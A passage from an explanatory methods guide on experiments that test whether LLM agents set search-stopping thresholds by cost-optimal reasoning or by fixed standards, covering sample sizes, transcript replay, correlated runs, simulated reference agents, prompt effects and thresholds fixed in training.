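|---|---|---|
| Threshold 80, noise 10 | 16% | 84% |
| Threshold 75, noise 10 | 31% | 93% |
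| Threshold 80, noise 20 | 31% | 69% |

If changing the fee raised the acceptance rate for the 70 from 16% to 31%, the agent might have lowered its threshold by 5 points or become less consistent. The acceptance rate for the 90 distinguishes these explanations, because it rises if the threshold dropped and falls if the agent became less consistent.

With several planted values in each condition, the experimenter can fit a single model to all the runs. One useful version writes the threshold as

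T = (1 − b)A + bR

where A is a fixed standard, R is the reservation value in that condition, and b measures how far the agent adjusts. A fixed standard gives b = 0, and cost-optimal search gives b = 1. The experimenter estimates A, b and σ together. To allow for a hidden cost, the experimenter can add the same unknown amount to the fee in every condition when calculating R.

A nonsignificant result isn't enough to support a fixed standard, since a small experiment may miss a real effect. The confidence interval has to exclude the shift that cost-optimal search predicts. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, for example, when agents had no added instructions or only a stated budget, useless evidence raised their answering rates by less than 6 percentage points even at the top of the confidence intervals. The enforced rule had a far larger effect, so the experiment could have detected a large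 response to the evidence.

### Replaying the same history

Another way to reduce noise is to give the agent the same history each time. The experimenter saves a transcript up to the moment when the agent sees the planted supplier, makes copies, and asks the model for its next action in each one. The copies can differ in a single number, such as the fee. Any difference in the acceptance rate is then due to that number or to chance.

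*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* shows how much separate runs can differ by chance. The paper tested Claude Sonnet 5 with and without the enforced rule, which couldn't have affected anything the agent did before the fifth result. Yet when the source recovered after one failure, the agent answered before seeing a real result on 5% of questions in one set of runs and on none in the other. When the source recovered after two failures, the figures were 12% and 7%.

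The researchers used replay to collect judgments and to find out what would have happened if an agent had answered earlier. In a replay of the supplier task, the agent may stick to a plan from its earlier reasoning, such as "I'll stop at 80", even though the fee in the copy is different. The experimenter should either remove that reasoning from the transcript or write the history by hand. The experimenter must also change every mention of the fee, including those in earlier tool results, so that the transcript doesn't contradict itself.

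The history should also be one that the agent might have produced. If the transcript shows the agent turning down a 95, the model could keep turning down good suppliers to stay consistent. A history of rejected poor suppliers is safer because almost any rule would reject them. The simplest design plants the option first, so there is no history to edit.

### Runs that are not independent

The calculation of 390 runs assumes that each run is independent. Four hundred runs from one transcript give a precise acceptance rate for that transcript, but they are weak evidence of whether another list or product name would produce the same result. If the software always picks the model's most likely next word, the runs may be nearly identical and count as a single observation.

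Suppose an experimenter runs 20 lists 20 times each, and the decisions on any one list have a correlation of 0.2. The 400 runs then carry about as much information as

400 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 83

independent runs. Using 400 different lists once each would be much better. The experimenter can vary the poor suppliers, the names and the starting point of the range while keeping the planted option in the same relative position.

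Running every list at both fees and comparing the results within each list also helps, because anything unusual about a list then affects both sides of the comparison. The list should be the unit of analysis. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole questions, so that all the decisions on a question stayed together.

The choice of comparison can also change the result. When Qwen3-32B had the stopping rule in its instructions, a run of useless results raised its answering rate by 8 percentage points across all the data. The effect was 2 points in comparisons within the same question and 17 points in comparisons within the same pattern of source failures. Experimenters should therefore choose the main comparison in advance. The researchers chose their main measure after seeing some results, so they tested its predictions again on new questions,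 and all 19 tests passed.

### Testing the test on agents with known rules

Before testing a language model, the experimenter can run simple programs through the same task and analysis. Each program follows one of the six rules, with noise added to its decisions. If the analysis often mislabels one of these programs, its label for a language model will be unreliable as well.

Published algorithms can supply some of the programs. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-$N$ for Inference Time Optimization* includes one cost-optimal rule for a known pool and one for a pool the program has to learn about. The learning version starts with a cautiously high estimate of the threshold, updates it after every draw, and stops when its best option exceeds the estimate. Best-of-N can serve as the fixed-sample program. Wan and colleagues' BEACON system is a second learning program. It searches longer when values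 are more spread out or more draws remain. BEACON can't stop before its third draw, so a planted option has to come third or later.

The simulations in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* show why it is worth comparing histories of equal length. When the researchers compared long and short runs of failures, a program that answered after five useless judgments in a row scored 44 points, less than the 50 for a program that always answered at its sixth action. When they compared histories of equal length, the first program scored 38 points and the second scored 0.

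The simpler comparison would also have been misleading for a real model. With its budget stated, Qwen3-32B scored 32 points on that comparison but 0 when the histories were the same length.

The simulations also showed that the measures can miss a program's rule when the action limit is too low. A program that needed seven useless results in a row scored zero on every measure because it was limited to eight actions. The supplier task has a similar problem with very high aspiration levels. On a list of ten, an agent with an aspiration level of 98 finds nothing acceptable 82% of the time, so it usually goes through the whole list and takes the best supplier, as it would under full comparison. A longer list makes the two rules easier to tell apart.

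Some rules are too similar to separate in a given task. Schunk and Winter compared each student's decisions with 116 candidate rules and chose the one that fitted best. For 47% of students, they couldn't tell whether the student ignored past fees or took them into account. For someone who doesn't mind risk, the threshold stays at €490 if they ignore past fees, and falls from €490 to only €483 by the 24th look if they count them. The students looked at about five prices on average, so the two rules rarely predicted different decisions. Simulating the rules before any real runs would reveal this problem, and the experimenter could then choose fees and planted values that make the predictions differ earlier.

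### When the threshold moves only part of the way

A real agent's results may fall between the rows of the prediction table. Suppose an agent's thresholds at fees of 0.5, 2 and 8 are 85, 80 and 70, while cost-optimal search predicts 90, 80 and 60. The agent's thresholds change half as much as predicted, so b is 0.5.

A constant hidden cost can't explain this pattern. The total costs that would justify the three thresholds are 1.1, 2 and 4.5. Subtracting the fees leaves hidden costs of about 0.6, 0 and −3.5, and a negative hidden cost makes little sense. The agent may instead be starting from a familiar standard and adjusting it too little for each fee.

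Alternatively, the average may combine two kinds of run. At a fee of 8, the agent might calculate a threshold of 60 in half the runs and use a standard of 80 in the rest. It would then accept a 70 half the time, as it would with a steady threshold of 70. Testing other planted values would reveal the difference only slowly, because the mixture looks much like a single threshold with more noise. Asking the agent for a binding minimum before each look would be quicker. Two clusters of answers, near 60 and 80, would point to a mixture.

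Partial adjustment can usefully be reported as a share of a reference agent's adjustment. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the stated rule in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* about a quarter as closely as the reference software did.

### When different prompts give different answers

A model may appear to follow different rules under different instructions. When the instructions stated the stopping rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 5 points more often if the source had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result. When the instructions instead set a price on each call, the difference was about 1 point and not significant. Similarly, Qwen3-8B came close to the optimal policy in *Calibrate-Then-Act* only when it was given the odds and could reason before acting.

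Averaging the results across prompts would be misleading, because if the threshold falls by 20 points under one prompt and does not change under another, the average fall of 10 points describes neither. The experimenter should run the main conditions under several prompts and report the results for each prompt separately, along with whether the model could reason before acting.

Telling the model to work out the expected gain also tests something different from simply asking it to find a supplier. The first shows whether it can do the calculation, and the second shows what it does without that instruction. A model that is cost-optimal only with the first prompt is capable of cost-optimal search but doesn't use it by default. Results from the prompt closest to the one a deployed agent will receive should get the most weight when predicting its behavior.

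### A threshold fixed in training

The hardest result to classify is a threshold that doesn't change with the fee but was a good choice for the tasks the model trained on. Suppose developers train an agent on the supplier task, with fees of 0.5, 2 and 8 appearing equally often, and use its score as the reward. The agent never learns to use the fee and settles on one threshold for every run.

For any given threshold, the average score falls in a straight line as the fee rises. The best single threshold is therefore the reservation value at the average fee, which is 3.5:

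100 − √(200 × 3.5) ≈ 73.5

This agent earns 73.5 points on average, while an agent that adjusts to each fee earns 76.7. Training would reward the adjustment with only about 3 extra points per run, which is small when scores vary by 10 points or more. Flat payoffs make the two rules hard to tell apart, and they may also make the better rule hard to learn.

AI agents seem to acquire fixed habits. *Calibrate-Then-Act* notes that ChatGPT's Deep Research tool always asked one round of clarifying questions before searching, and that the coding agent SWE-agent started by reading through the existing code. The file-reading model's habit of always testing first is another example. Training on search tasks doesn't necessarily teach an agent when to stop. When its source kept failing, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on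 45%. At a given step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer series of failures.

The threshold of 73.5 can reasonably be called satisficing, because during a run the agent compares each supplier with a fixed standard and ignores the fee given in its instructions. Caplin and colleagues describe Simon's idea in similar terms, as a rule of thumb that works adequately across many environments without being tuned to each one. Treating the agent as a satisficer also lets us predict its behavior outside the training range. At a fee of 20, it would keep its threshold and earn about 11 points on average, instead of the 37 it could earn by lowering the threshold to 37.

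The case against is that training set the threshold using the costs and the pool. It adjusted the threshold until the expected gain from another look matched the average fee, which is the calculation behind cost-optimal search. If a programmer had worked out 73.5 in advance and written it into the software, few people would say they had ignored the costs. A fixed threshold might even be the best policy once the effort of thinking is counted, because working out a new threshold in every run adds only about 3 points.

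Retraining could help distinguish the two descriptions. If developers retrained the agent with fees that averaged 8, a threshold that came from the costs should move to 60. A standard the model picked up elsewhere, such as from exam marks, would be less likely to move. Researchers can try this with small open models, but outsiders usually can't with commercial ones.

First-acceptable stopping is the better label for predicting how a trained agent will respond to a change in the fee, because the agent's threshold won't change. The experimenter can report separately whether that threshold would have been optimal on average in training. If so, the agent may do well in familiar settings but still overspend badly when calls become expensive.
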